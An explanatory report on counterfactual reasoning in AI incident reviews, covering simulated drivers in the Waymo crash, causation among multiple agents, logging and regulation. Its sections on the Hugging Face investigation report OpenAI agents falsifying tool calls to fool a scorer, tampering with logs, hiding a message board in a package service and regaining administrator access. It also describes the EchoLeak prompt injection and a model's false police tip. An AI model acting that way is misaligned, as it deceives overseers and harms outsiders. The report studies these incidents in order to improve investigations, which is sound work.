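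The company could get some evidence by sending unannounced test alerts. If engineers stop the agent in time in 14 of 20 tests, the estimated response rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. If stopping the agent in time saves the data nine times out of ten, the alert would have prevented the loss with a probability of about 63%. Prevention is more likely than not only if the response rate is above about 56% (0.5/0.9), and 20 tests with this result are too few to establish that because the interval extends down to 46%.

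The tests also need to reproduce the monitor's false alarms. An engineer who gets three alerts a week will probably treat each one differently from one who gets three hundred a day. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating harm caused by groups of agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) remark that one of their own alarms, if badly calibrated, "either saturates operators with escalations or never fires". A monitor that catches more dangerous actions because it flags nearly everything may therefore prevent fewer of them.

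The engineer's circumstances that day can matter more than the average. The chance of a quick response was above 70% if they were answering messages throughout those ten minutes, and much lower if they were on a train without a connection. Someone who reads an alert promptly may still decide that nothing is wrong, as OpenAI's staff did with the June alert.

### A child in Santa Monica

The most developed practice comes from road safety, where researchers reconstruct a crash on a computer and put a simulated driver in one of the vehicles.

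On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, then crossed the street quickly between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

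Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the taxi had braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver".

That is a claim about a single incident, and crash statistics can't settle it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. These rates are good evidence that the taxis are safer overall, but a human driver might still have avoided hitting this child entirely.

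Waymo did not name its model or give the inputs. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, infers that the claim is based on something like NIEON, Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. This is plausible, since NIEON is the company's established model of human reactions.

### How the attentive driver works

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues described NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 Waymo paper. The simulation has three stages.

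1. The simulated human starts with the taxi's own position and speed at the moment the conflict begins.
2. The human keeps going for a response time, which comes from a statistical model fitted to real drivers. Annotators mark when the surprising event starts and ends, and the response time rises in a straight line with the gap between the two.
3. The human brakes, alone or while swerving left or right. Deceleration builds up at 30 m/s³ until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes about 0.28 seconds.

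*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) adds that Waymo counts the best of the three manoeuvres, although a real driver would have to choose one. Waymo also sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. Both choices make NIEON harder to beat. Waymo can also make the simulated driver quicker or slower by changing the line's intercept.

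If Waymo used the published braking values in Santa Monica and the modeled driver only braked, slowing from 17 to 14 mph means the driver had been braking for about 0.3 seconds at contact. If the driver had started braking a quarter of a second earlier, the impact speed would have been about 6 mph, much like the taxi's. The whole difference that Waymo reported could therefore come from a quarter of a second in one estimated response time. NIEON uses a single estimate for each situation, but attentive people's response times vary, so a range of impact speeds would have been more informative than one figure.

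Such a simulation must also assume a path for the child. Her recorded path is a reasonable choice here, because the simulated run differs from the real one for less than a second.

### Caution before the conflict

The main criticism is that NIEON takes the first stage, the taxi's approach, as given, so it can't show whether a person would have approached differently. Koopman argues that the right comparison is a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks, and that a child stepping out between stopped cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He adds in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver might have taken a different route. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough.

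A rough calculation suggests that the approach speed mattered a great deal. Suppose the simulated driver approached at 17 mph, took one second to respond and hit the child at 14 mph. With the same response time and braking, a driver who was in the same place when she appeared but travelling at 15 mph would have hit her at about 7 mph, and one travelling at 14 mph would have stopped in time. So a driver who slowed down by 3 mph on seeing the queue of cars would have done better than the taxi did, even without its fast reactions.

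Waymo's own research supports the emphasis on caution. Scanlon and colleagues put the company's software into reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 36 cases, the software had to respond to someone else's unexpected action and could potentially avoid a collision. Ordinary driving, such as keeping to the speed limit and slowing early, was enough in 20 of them. The other 16 required emergency braking or steering. The software prevented 12 of those collisions, and NIEON, starting from the same position and speed, prevented 10. In one of the remaining cases, NIEON had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the original driver, because it started at the software's speed, which was a little higher than the driver's.

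The paper warns that comparisons with NIEON evaluate only what happens after a conflict has emerged, but Waymo's public statement omitted that warning. Waymo's figure may be right for a driver who suddenly took over at 17 mph, but it does not support a claim that an attentive human would have done worse on that street that morning. The critics don't know that a human would have done better, either. The taxi was already 8 mph below the limit, and not every parent or commuter slows down further near a school. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

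The child's reactions would also be harder to ignore in a model where the taxi was cautious earlier. If the taxi had crept along the street from the corner, she might have seen it and waited, or judged that she had time to cross. Waymo's collision tests avoid some of these problems by ending early. If the taxi brakes hard for a pedestrian and another car might then hit it, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* leaves out the second collision, because including it would require a probabilistic estimate of how others behave.

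### Checking a simulated driver against real ones

Even official driver models can react differently from real drivers. A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which crashes such a driver could have prevented. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They removed the real driver's braking from each recording and kept the car at a constant speed until the model braked. The other car followed its recorded path whatever the model did.

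One driver model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It crashed in three of the cases. The other model generally braked much earlier than the real drivers had. A reviewer who relied on the first model would have classified three crashes as unpreventable, although ordinary drivers had avoided them.

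The sample favours the humans, since a near-crash is by definition a case in which the driver avoided a collision. But only three of the 685 events from which the sample came were crashes, so this can explain little of the result. The finding doesn't carry over directly to NIEON, which is a different model, but it does show that a reviewer should ask for a comparison with real people in the same type of conflict. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer model, ReD, based on research with TU Delft, as a benchmark for a careful, competent driver's ability to avoid collisions. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), an earlier version of that research, discloses that Waymo employed four of the researchers.

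For the clean-up agent, the equivalent check would be to compare a simulated engineer's approvals and refusals with those of real engineers, including on requests that the real engineers wrongly approved.

### When any of several agents could have caused the harm

Other agents can make a harm hard to prevent even if they don't react to one another. Suppose the company runs five clean-up agents, and a purge that destroys the customer's data runs at midnight if at least one of them has requested it. Each agent independently has a 0.5 chance of making the request. The data survives only if all five refrain, so the probability of harm is

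1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.969

Without one of the agents, the probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.938. Removing any single agent lowers it by only 0.031, while removing all five lowers it by 0.969.

An agent's request for the purge was decisive only if none of the other four agents had made one. Given that the purge ran, the probability that a particular agent made the decisive request is 0.031/0.969, or about 3%. A reviewer who applies the but-for test to one agent at a time will therefore usually find that none of them made a difference, even though the purge would not have run if none had requested it. Sardianos and colleagues worry about "attribution laundering", in which agents could deliberately exploit this by spreading a harmful act among themselves.

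Reactions can produce the same result with only two agents. Suppose agent 1 deletes a folder at noon. Agent 2 arrives five minutes later, finds nothing to delete and moves on. If agent 1 had not been there, agent 2 would have deleted the folder. Under the but-for test, agent 1 is not a cause of the loss, because the data would have been lost anyway, even though agent 2 deleted nothing.

### Actual causation and its costs

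The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed an account of actual causation, which concerns whether one event caused another in a particular case. In Halpern's later version, an event is a cause if we can hold some set of other events as they actually occurred and find that the harm would not have happened without it. Sardianos and colleagues call holding events fixed in this way "pinning". If we pin agent 2's inaction and remove agent 1, the folder survives, so agent 1 caused the loss, which matches what most people would say.

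Pinning does not identify any one agent as the cause of the midnight purge. Suppose three of the five agents requested it. If we remove one request and hold the other two fixed, the purge still runs. Under the later version, the three requests together are the cause, and each request is only part of it.

The original version also allowed other events to take values they did not really have. If two of the three agents had made no request, the third would be decisive, so each request counts as a cause by itself. An associated measure sets an agent's degree of responsibility at 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other events that must change to make the agent decisive. Here k is 2, so each agent's responsibility is one third.

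These answers are less useful for prevention. Agent 1 caused the loss of the folder, but removing agent 1 would have delayed the loss by only five minutes. To call agent 1 a cause, we had to assume that agent 2 would still have done nothing, which we know to be false. The result may matter for blame, but a developer who acted on it alone would not prevent the next loss.

The method also requires a causal model of how each agent would have behaved, which an investigator rarely has. Finding the right events to pin can take a lot of searching too, because with 20 other agents there are over a million possible sets. An investigator who tries only sets of three or fewer still has 1,351 to test, and replaying each one 100 times would take about 135,000 runs.

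The extra work also doesn't guarantee an answer that people will accept. Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched the human participants' judgements.

### What HANSARD would measure

HANSARD replaces the hand-written causal model with replay. It measures an agent's effect by suppressing the agent, rerunning the others so that they can compensate, and recording how far the probability of harm falls. For a group, it suppresses all the members at once. A third measure suppresses an agent while holding selected events fixed, to find causes under Halpern's later definition.

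The "synergy residual" then compares the group with its members:

residual = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each one) / effect of removing all agents

For the five agents, this is (0.969 − 5 × 0.031) / 0.969, or about 0.84. The next table compares that with three cases in which the agents are certain to act.

| How the harm arises | Effect of removing each agent | Effect of removing all | Residual |
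|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five agents can cause it, each with probability 0.5 | 0.031 each | 0.969 | 0.84 |
| One agent causes it alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three agents must all act | 1 each | 1 | −2 |
| Agent 1 must act, and so must agent 2 or agent 3 | 1, 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

A value near 1 indicates redundancy that the but-for test would miss, but a value of 0 doesn't rule redundancy out. In the last row, agents 2 and 3 can each replace the other, yet the residual is the same as if one agent had acted alone. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied such mixed cases. A high value isn't evidence of bad intentions, because engineers often build in redundancy to keep a service running.

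HANSARD would also divide the group's effect among its members using the Shapley value. Each of the five agents then gets 0.194, more than six times the effect of removing one agent.

Nobody has yet tested any of this. Sardianos and colleagues describe an architecture, not a working system, and say the largest gap is knowing when a replay is valid. In their replays, the other agents can react to an agent's absence, but tools return recorded responses, which don't cover new commands. The search for events to pin could also produce false causes, as CausalFlow's could, because an agent counts as a cause if any one set of pinned events gives a statistically significant effect.

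In practice, a developer would rarely remove every agent, and would more often change the instructions or safeguards the agents share. Suppose that having to ask first cuts each agent's chance of requesting the purge from 0.5 to 0.1. If only one agent has to ask, the probability of harm falls from 0.969 to 0.944. If all five do, it falls to 0.41. Reviewers who tested the new policy on one agent at a time would reject a change that more than halves the risk.

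## Keeping the records that make the question answerable

If the company had kept only a list of the files its clean-up agent deleted, a reviewer could describe the loss but test almost no claim about what would have prevented it. Many of the records needed for such tests exist only while the agent is running, so the company has to decide what to save before anything goes wrong.

### What each record is for

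The exact model input is everything the model received before an action, in the form it arrived. Scaffolding often shortens the history of a long run, so this input can differ from what people and tools originally wrote. If a summary dropped the sentence "Never touch the billing folder", the original text would contain a warning that the agent never received. To settle component claims, a reviewer also needs the inputs to monitors and filters.

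Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories omit the details that would show why the assistant complied. An investigator with the exact email Copilot received could run it through the repaired system to test whether the fix works.

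If a company saves action probabilities, reviewers can test rate claims using ordinary logs, because off-policy evaluation uses those probabilities to calculate its weights. The company only needs to save the probability of each token the model chose. A reviewer can later find the new policy's probability for the same token by running that policy on the saved input.

A reviewer can use the sampler's settings and its position in the stream of random numbers to work out what the agent would have done, with the same random draws, at the first decision where the new policy differs. The seed alone is not enough, which is why restored snapshots diverged from the live run in the experiment described earlier.

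An environment snapshot, including memory and running programs, makes replay possible, and the harm rates from replay give the bounds for an incident claim.

The reviewer can use the recorded tool responses to check that a restored run is still following the original. Precise timestamps matter too, because if the deletion took ten minutes and the log is accurate only to the hour, nobody can tell whether an alert would have reached the engineer in time.

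Version records show which policy was in force during the incident. Without them, a reviewer may test a monitor that somebody improved afterward.

Any claim about what a group of agents would have done without one of its members depends on the messages between them, which include anything one agent can write and another can read. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their message board inside a service for distributing software packages, where few people would have thought to look for one.

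Re-running the agent also requires the model itself, in working order. A version name is no help once the provider has retired that version.

A company should also record why it chose a policy for each job, since unrecorded reasons can bias a rate claim. It should record when people saw, answered or ignored the agent's requests and alerts, because a claim about a confirmation step or a monitor depends on how people respond.

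Ezell and colleagues drew up their list for a different purpose, to find out why an incident happened. It has three parts: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Much of it matches the records above, including complete inputs, versions, random seeds and access to the model. It does not include action probabilities, the position in the random stream or a restartable copy of the environment. It does include the state of each tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. That is enough to show what an agent bought, but usually not enough to restart the agent from the same situation.

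Their list also includes a history of changes to each model's training data, feedback and learning methods, which replay doesn't need. A reviewer would need that history to assess claims about training, such as the claim that closing the agents' message board in May would have produced a less troublesome model by July.

### What the records cost

Text takes little storage if the company saves only what is new at each step. Suppose the clean-up agent takes 100 steps and reads 1,000 new tokens at each one. Saving the whole input every time would take about 20 megabytes per run, while saving only the new text would take 0.4 megabytes, though the company must then also keep the code that assembles the input. Probabilities can take far more space. For a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, saving all the probabilities behind 5,000 tokens of output would take about 4 gigabytes, while saving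 only those of the chosen tokens would take about 20 kilobytes.

Snapshots take up the most storage per run. Twenty full copies of a 50-gigabyte server take up 1,000 gigabytes. If 0.5% of the data changes between copies and the company saves one full copy plus the changes, the total is about 55 gigabytes. The company could also have used a snapshot taken before the deletion to restore the customer's data.

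A company may want to save money by deleting the logs of runs that went well, but it would then be unable to estimate how often harm occurs. It can instead keep a random sample of those logs, each chosen with a known probability. Of the 5,000 jobs in the earlier example, it could keep all 490 harmful runs under policy A, one in 20 of A's harmless runs, and all 100 runs under B, because B has too few to sample. The company would then store about 810 logs instead of 5,000, and the reviewer would count each sampled harmless run under A as 20 runs.

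Privacy is a more serious obstacle than storage. A complete log can contain passwords, private letters and medical details, and a snapshot of a customer's server contains whatever the customer keeps there. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators the complete ones on request. They also recommend deleting complete logs after a limited time unless an investigation requires keeping them longer. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

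Keeping logs for only 30 days is not enough for harms that come to light slowly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, when a 30-day log would already have been deleted. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Logs kept for 30 days would have gone back only to June 20 and missed everything that happened in May.

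Records can also help an attacker. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Evidence of an attack and preserved copies of dangerous models therefore belong where no agent can read them.

Candid records also create legal risk. Hoefer points out that a report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time helps prevent the next incident, but can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Aviation has one answer to this. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, the US safety reporting system sends pilots' reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees them.

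Which records to keep depends on what the agent could do. The next table lists a suggested minimum for a low-stakes agent, whose worst plausible mistake would be easy to undo, and for a high-stakes agent, whose mistakes could be permanent or affect outsiders.

| Record | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything the model read | Everything the model, monitors and filters read |
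| Action probabilities | None | Probability of each chosen token |
| Randomness | Sampler settings | Settings, seeds and stream positions |
| Environment | Ordinary backups | Snapshot before each irreversible action |
| Tool responses | Complete, with times | The same, plus a second record made outside the agent's reach |
| Versions | Names of model, instructions and safeguards | Working copies of instructions and safeguards |
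| Messages between agents | Those sent through official channels | Everything agents write to shared systems |
| Model | Version name | Runnable copy, or the provider's written promise of access |
| People | Approvals and refusals | The same, plus when each alert arrived and who read it |
| Time kept | 90 days | Two years |

The clean-up agent belongs in the high-stakes column because it can permanently delete customers' data. Its operators should also occasionally restore a snapshot and compare it with the live run, since a faulty snapshot may otherwise go unnoticed until somebody needs it.

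### What gaps did to one investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by Wijk and colleagues shows how much missing records can matter, even when a developer cooperates.

The investigators could not use the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking up a model that had just led an attack was sensible, but it meant that the investigators could not repeatedly restart an agent from the moment it found the message board and count how often it joined in. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, but results for one model need not hold for another. OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, so the experiment may still be possible in a sealed environment.

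The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct these. The investigators therefore searched the transcripts for places where the real time happened to appear, for example in the output of a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. They checked this method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved and found it accurate in most cases.

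The remaining errors affected questions of cause. Three agents seemed to have falsified parts of their records earlier than the agent whose method later spread to others. The investigators could not tell whether the three had failed to publicise their discoveries or the estimated times were wrong. Someone would need to know this to judge whether stopping that one agent would have prevented the spread.

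At first, the biggest problem was that the records were incomplete. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it provided all of the two models' transcripts from the period that mentioned the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

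To measure how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six they found the agent but not the action, and they could not trace the last one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board (the 95% interval for a sample of 100 is about 86% to 97%). Any reviewer with two overlapping sources of records can run the same simple check.

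A record that is 90% complete is enough to estimate how many agents took part in the attack, but it is less reliable for reconstructing a chain of events. If each event had an independent 90% chance of being recorded, the record of a ten-event chain would be complete only 35% of the time.

The gaps may not have been random. Some activity disappeared when agents' isolated environments were reset, and Wijk and colleagues saw weak signs that tampering by the agents had caused some of the resets. If so, records would be most likely to go missing when an agent was doing something it shouldn't.

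Records can also be too long for investigators to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits in six days. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and they made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators also couldn't rule out that Sol, which had taken part in the incident, was misleading them.

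### Records that agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded action did not match what the agent had done. Agents falsified the calls to fool an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases. They found no case up to July 13 in which an agent had successfully changed earlier entries.

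OpenAI's account differs. Its technical report says that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, or if OpenAI meant only that nobody changed entries after they were written. But Wijk and colleagues guessed that a model checking the agents' work would have read transcripts like theirs. If they are right, the accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI could resolve this by saying exactly which logs it meant and running its monitors on the 96 transcripts.

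A false log entry undermines some counterfactual claims more than others. Suppose the clean-up agent's log shows a harmless command where the agent deleted a folder. A reviewer runs a monitor on the log, and it raises no flag. If the monitor would have read the same false entry during the run, the test is valid and the monitor would have missed the deletion. If it would have watched the server directly, the reviewer can't tell from the test whether it would have flagged the deletion.

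Tamper-resistant storage prevents an agent from changing an entry later, but it also preserves an entry that was false when it was written. To detect a false entry, a reviewer needs a second record from a source the agent can't influence, such as the server's own list of files that disappeared.

### Access for investigators

Outside reviewers need access to the records. Wijk and colleagues could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and both sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well safeguards worked or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report.

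The investigators praised OpenAI's openness and said the report noted any important redactions. They also wrote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission shows a weakness of voluntary access, since it makes investigators depend on the goodwill of the company they are investigating.

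Ezell and colleagues propose that developers set up secure access programmes before they are needed. Investigators could work on site or through a special interface, with the same model version and software environment as in the incident. This is the most valuable kind of access for testing a counterfactual claim, because an outsider can run the control as well as the changed policy.

### What the rules require

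The EU's AI Act requires logging, but most of the systems this duty covers don't have to comply yet. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them to record events automatically, must generally keep the logs for at least six months, and must report serious incidents. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026), an amending regulation has moved the deadline for most of these systems to December 2, 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the Act will take full effect in 2028. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mostly given itself more time.

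An agent that tidies files is unlikely to count as high-risk even then. But Mills notes that a company that adapts somebody else's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties, so a general-purpose agent could come under the logging rules if its owner gave it a high-risk job.

The Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, companies that sign must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. However, a company could describe the chain of events without keeping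 anything that would let an outsider re-run the agent.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The threshold is high. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet it. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours but is not due to take effect until January 2027. Both laws mainly require developers to tell the state that an incident has happened, and neither specifies what a developer must save from an agent's run.

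Federal guidance covers evidence more fully, but it is voluntary. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including one on collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. Hoefer summarises the guidance as calling for preserved evidence, tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and a reconstruction of what the agents did.

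The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits set by its operator. The clean-up agent's mistake probably doesn't qualify, because its operator allowed it to delete files and it chose the wrong ones. The guidance also recommends single-use infrastructure, which a developer discards after each task. This is good for security, but discarding the infrastructure destroys the state that a replay would need unless somebody copies that state first.

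GovAI's main criticism is that current regimes do not reliably ensure that anyone reports incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety across the industry. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules do not require independent external investigations or routine sharing of the lessons. GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and to specify what data developers must preserve.

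As of December 2026, none of these laws requires records sufficient for replay, so a developer could comply with all of them and still be unable to restart its agent from the moment before the harm. The federal practices come closer, but reconstructing what an agent did is easier than finding out what it would have done under a different policy.

A proposal called SAFE, which more than 120 organisations support, according to TinyFish, would require companies to preserve nine categories of evidence after a reportable event. The categories TinyFish names include prompts, execution traces, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. With these records, reviewers could check many component claims. A rule meant to make replay possible would also have to cover snapshots and random numbers, and specify how long a provider must keep a retired model in working order. Customers who use a model over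 the internet can't save the model themselves, though they can save almost everything else on the list.

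## Writing the finding, and judging someone else's

A reviewer writing a finding knows how the run ended, which the agent's operators did not know during the run. This hindsight can make the harm look more foreseeable than it was, and some safety researchers think this is a reason to keep counterfactuals out of reviews altogether.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003) reports the classic experiment. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. The other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one.

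Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons Fischhoff made across several events, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Asking students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome hardly helped. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher.

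The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave weight to British officers having learned caution after early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won thought this mattered little. Similarly, a folder name that nobody would have noticed before the clean-up agent's mistake may look like an obvious warning afterwards.

The evidence for this effect is mixed. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication, with 890 people, and two failed ones. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, has a better replication record so far. Baron and Hershey (1988) found in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that students rated the thinking behind the same decisions as better when the results were good. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision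 Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first of that paper's five studies with 692 people instead of 20 and found the same bias.

Language models that write reviews can make a similar mistake. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models tasks with two tools, one of which had a clearly better record over at least 180 runs. After the better tool failed by chance, each model wrote a lesson from the failure. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the tools' full record, and chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting the writer say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. A company that has a model write its reviews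 should at least let it say that nothing needs to change.

A reviewer can rightly use the loss as evidence about the job in which it occurred, as in Pearl's first step. But it is much weaker evidence of what an operator could have foreseen. An operator who knew only that this was a clean-up job faced a 10% risk under policy A, and the loss doesn't raise that risk in retrospect.

A reviewer can test whether the loss was foreseeable by mixing the alert that preceded it with ordinary alerts and showing them all to engineers who don't know which is which. If only 3 out of 20 engineers would have stopped the agent, the reviewer should not write that the engineer on shift ought to have known better.

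### The case against "they should have"

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, quotes an official US report on an airliner that crashed in windshear. According to the report, the aircraft could have survived if the crew had held the nose up at 15 degrees, set a certain thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. Dekker objects that this proves only what could have happened under "minute and often utopian conditions" and doesn't explain why the crew acted as it did. An investigator working back from the crash sees a series of choices that the crew got wrong, but the crew may not have seen any choice to make.

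Johan Bergström of Lund University makes the same criticism of the report on the 2013 Asiana Airlines crash in San Francisco. In a talk that Adaptive Capacity Labs transcribed, he says that investigators who list what pilots did not do are analysing "an imagined system in a parallel universe".

Nygard, who writes about software failures, adds that there is no limit to the counterfactuals people can propose. When a full disk stops a program, someone can say the failure would not have happened if administrators had deleted old files, if they had monitored the disk, or if the company had never adopted that kind of system. Each of these statements also suggests that somebody was negligent, so the people involved defend themselves by blaming somebody else.

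These critics are right that a counterfactual doesn't explain behaviour. "The agent did not ask for confirmation" doesn't show why the agent thought a customer's folder was unwanted, and a good review should explain that too. But Nygard goes too far in arguing that a counterfactual has no place in an account of causes because it describes something that didn't happen. Saying that a full disk caused a failure normally implies that the program would have worked if the disk had had space.

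Official investigators use counterfactual reasoning openly. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, in *Investigation report terminology*, counts something as a contributing factor if the accident "would probably not have occurred" without it. Counterfactual wording may also do less harm than the critics fear. Van Rooij (2024), in *Counterfactuals and their implications*, gave people an accident report with or without counterfactual statements and found no significant difference in how harshly they judged the operator. This was a single master's thesis, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

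Dekker argues more convincingly that investigators choose which counterfactuals to report. Dekker's handbook, *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, describes two official inquiries into one crash. The airline blamed the air traffic controller, among other things, while the authority that employed the controller blamed the pilots. Dekker thinks both were right about the factors they listed, since removing any of them would probably have changed what happened, but wrong to leave out the others. A finding about confirmation should therefore not present the lack of it as the only cause of the loss.

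### What the decision requires

Dekker accepts that counterfactuals can help in choosing countermeasures. Nygard suggests rewriting them as statements about the future, such as "If we configure file purging, then this won't happen again." This is good advice, but "won't happen again" is too strong. Policy B still causes harm in 4% of runs, so the clean-up company can only say that losses will be rarer if its agent asks first.

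That is a rate claim, and the company needs only rate claims to choose a fix. If it runs 5,000 jobs a year, policy B will prevent about 300 losses a year. If B takes two minutes of an engineer's time per job, it will also take about 170 hours a year. The company can weigh the losses against the hours without knowing whether B would have saved this customer's data. It should probably adopt B even if it learns that B would have made no difference that day.

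Compensation and a finding that somebody's choice of policy caused this harm both depend on the incident claim. To find that person at fault, a reviewer must also show that the person could reasonably have known better, which is the judgement that hindsight is most likely to distort. A reviewer who has only a rate claim can recommend a fix but should not assign blame for the loss.

### Wording that the evidence permits

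The table shows what each kind of claim requires, using the clean-up agent as the example.

| Claim | Evidence required | Assumptions to declare | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Exact recorded input, run through the version in force at the time | The component would have received the same input | "The monitor flags this deletion in 19 of 20 tries." |
| Rate | Randomised trial, or logs with overlap | No hidden common causes in the logs; future jobs resemble these | "On jobs like this, asking first cuts losses from about 10% to 4%." |
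| Rate from a given moment | Re-runs from a restored state, both changed and unchanged | The restored state is accurate; people respond as they would have | "From this point, the agent destroyed the data in 90% of unchanged runs and 18% with approval." |
| Incident, as a range | Harm rates under both policies | The rates apply to this job | "The probability that asking first would have prevented this loss is between 0.6 and 1." |
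| Incident, as one figure | The same harm rates | A named noise model | "It is 0.6 if asking first never causes a loss that immediate deletion would have avoided." |
| Incident, unqualified | A known mechanism that rules out harm under the alternative | The mechanism would have worked that day | "Asking first would have prevented this loss." |

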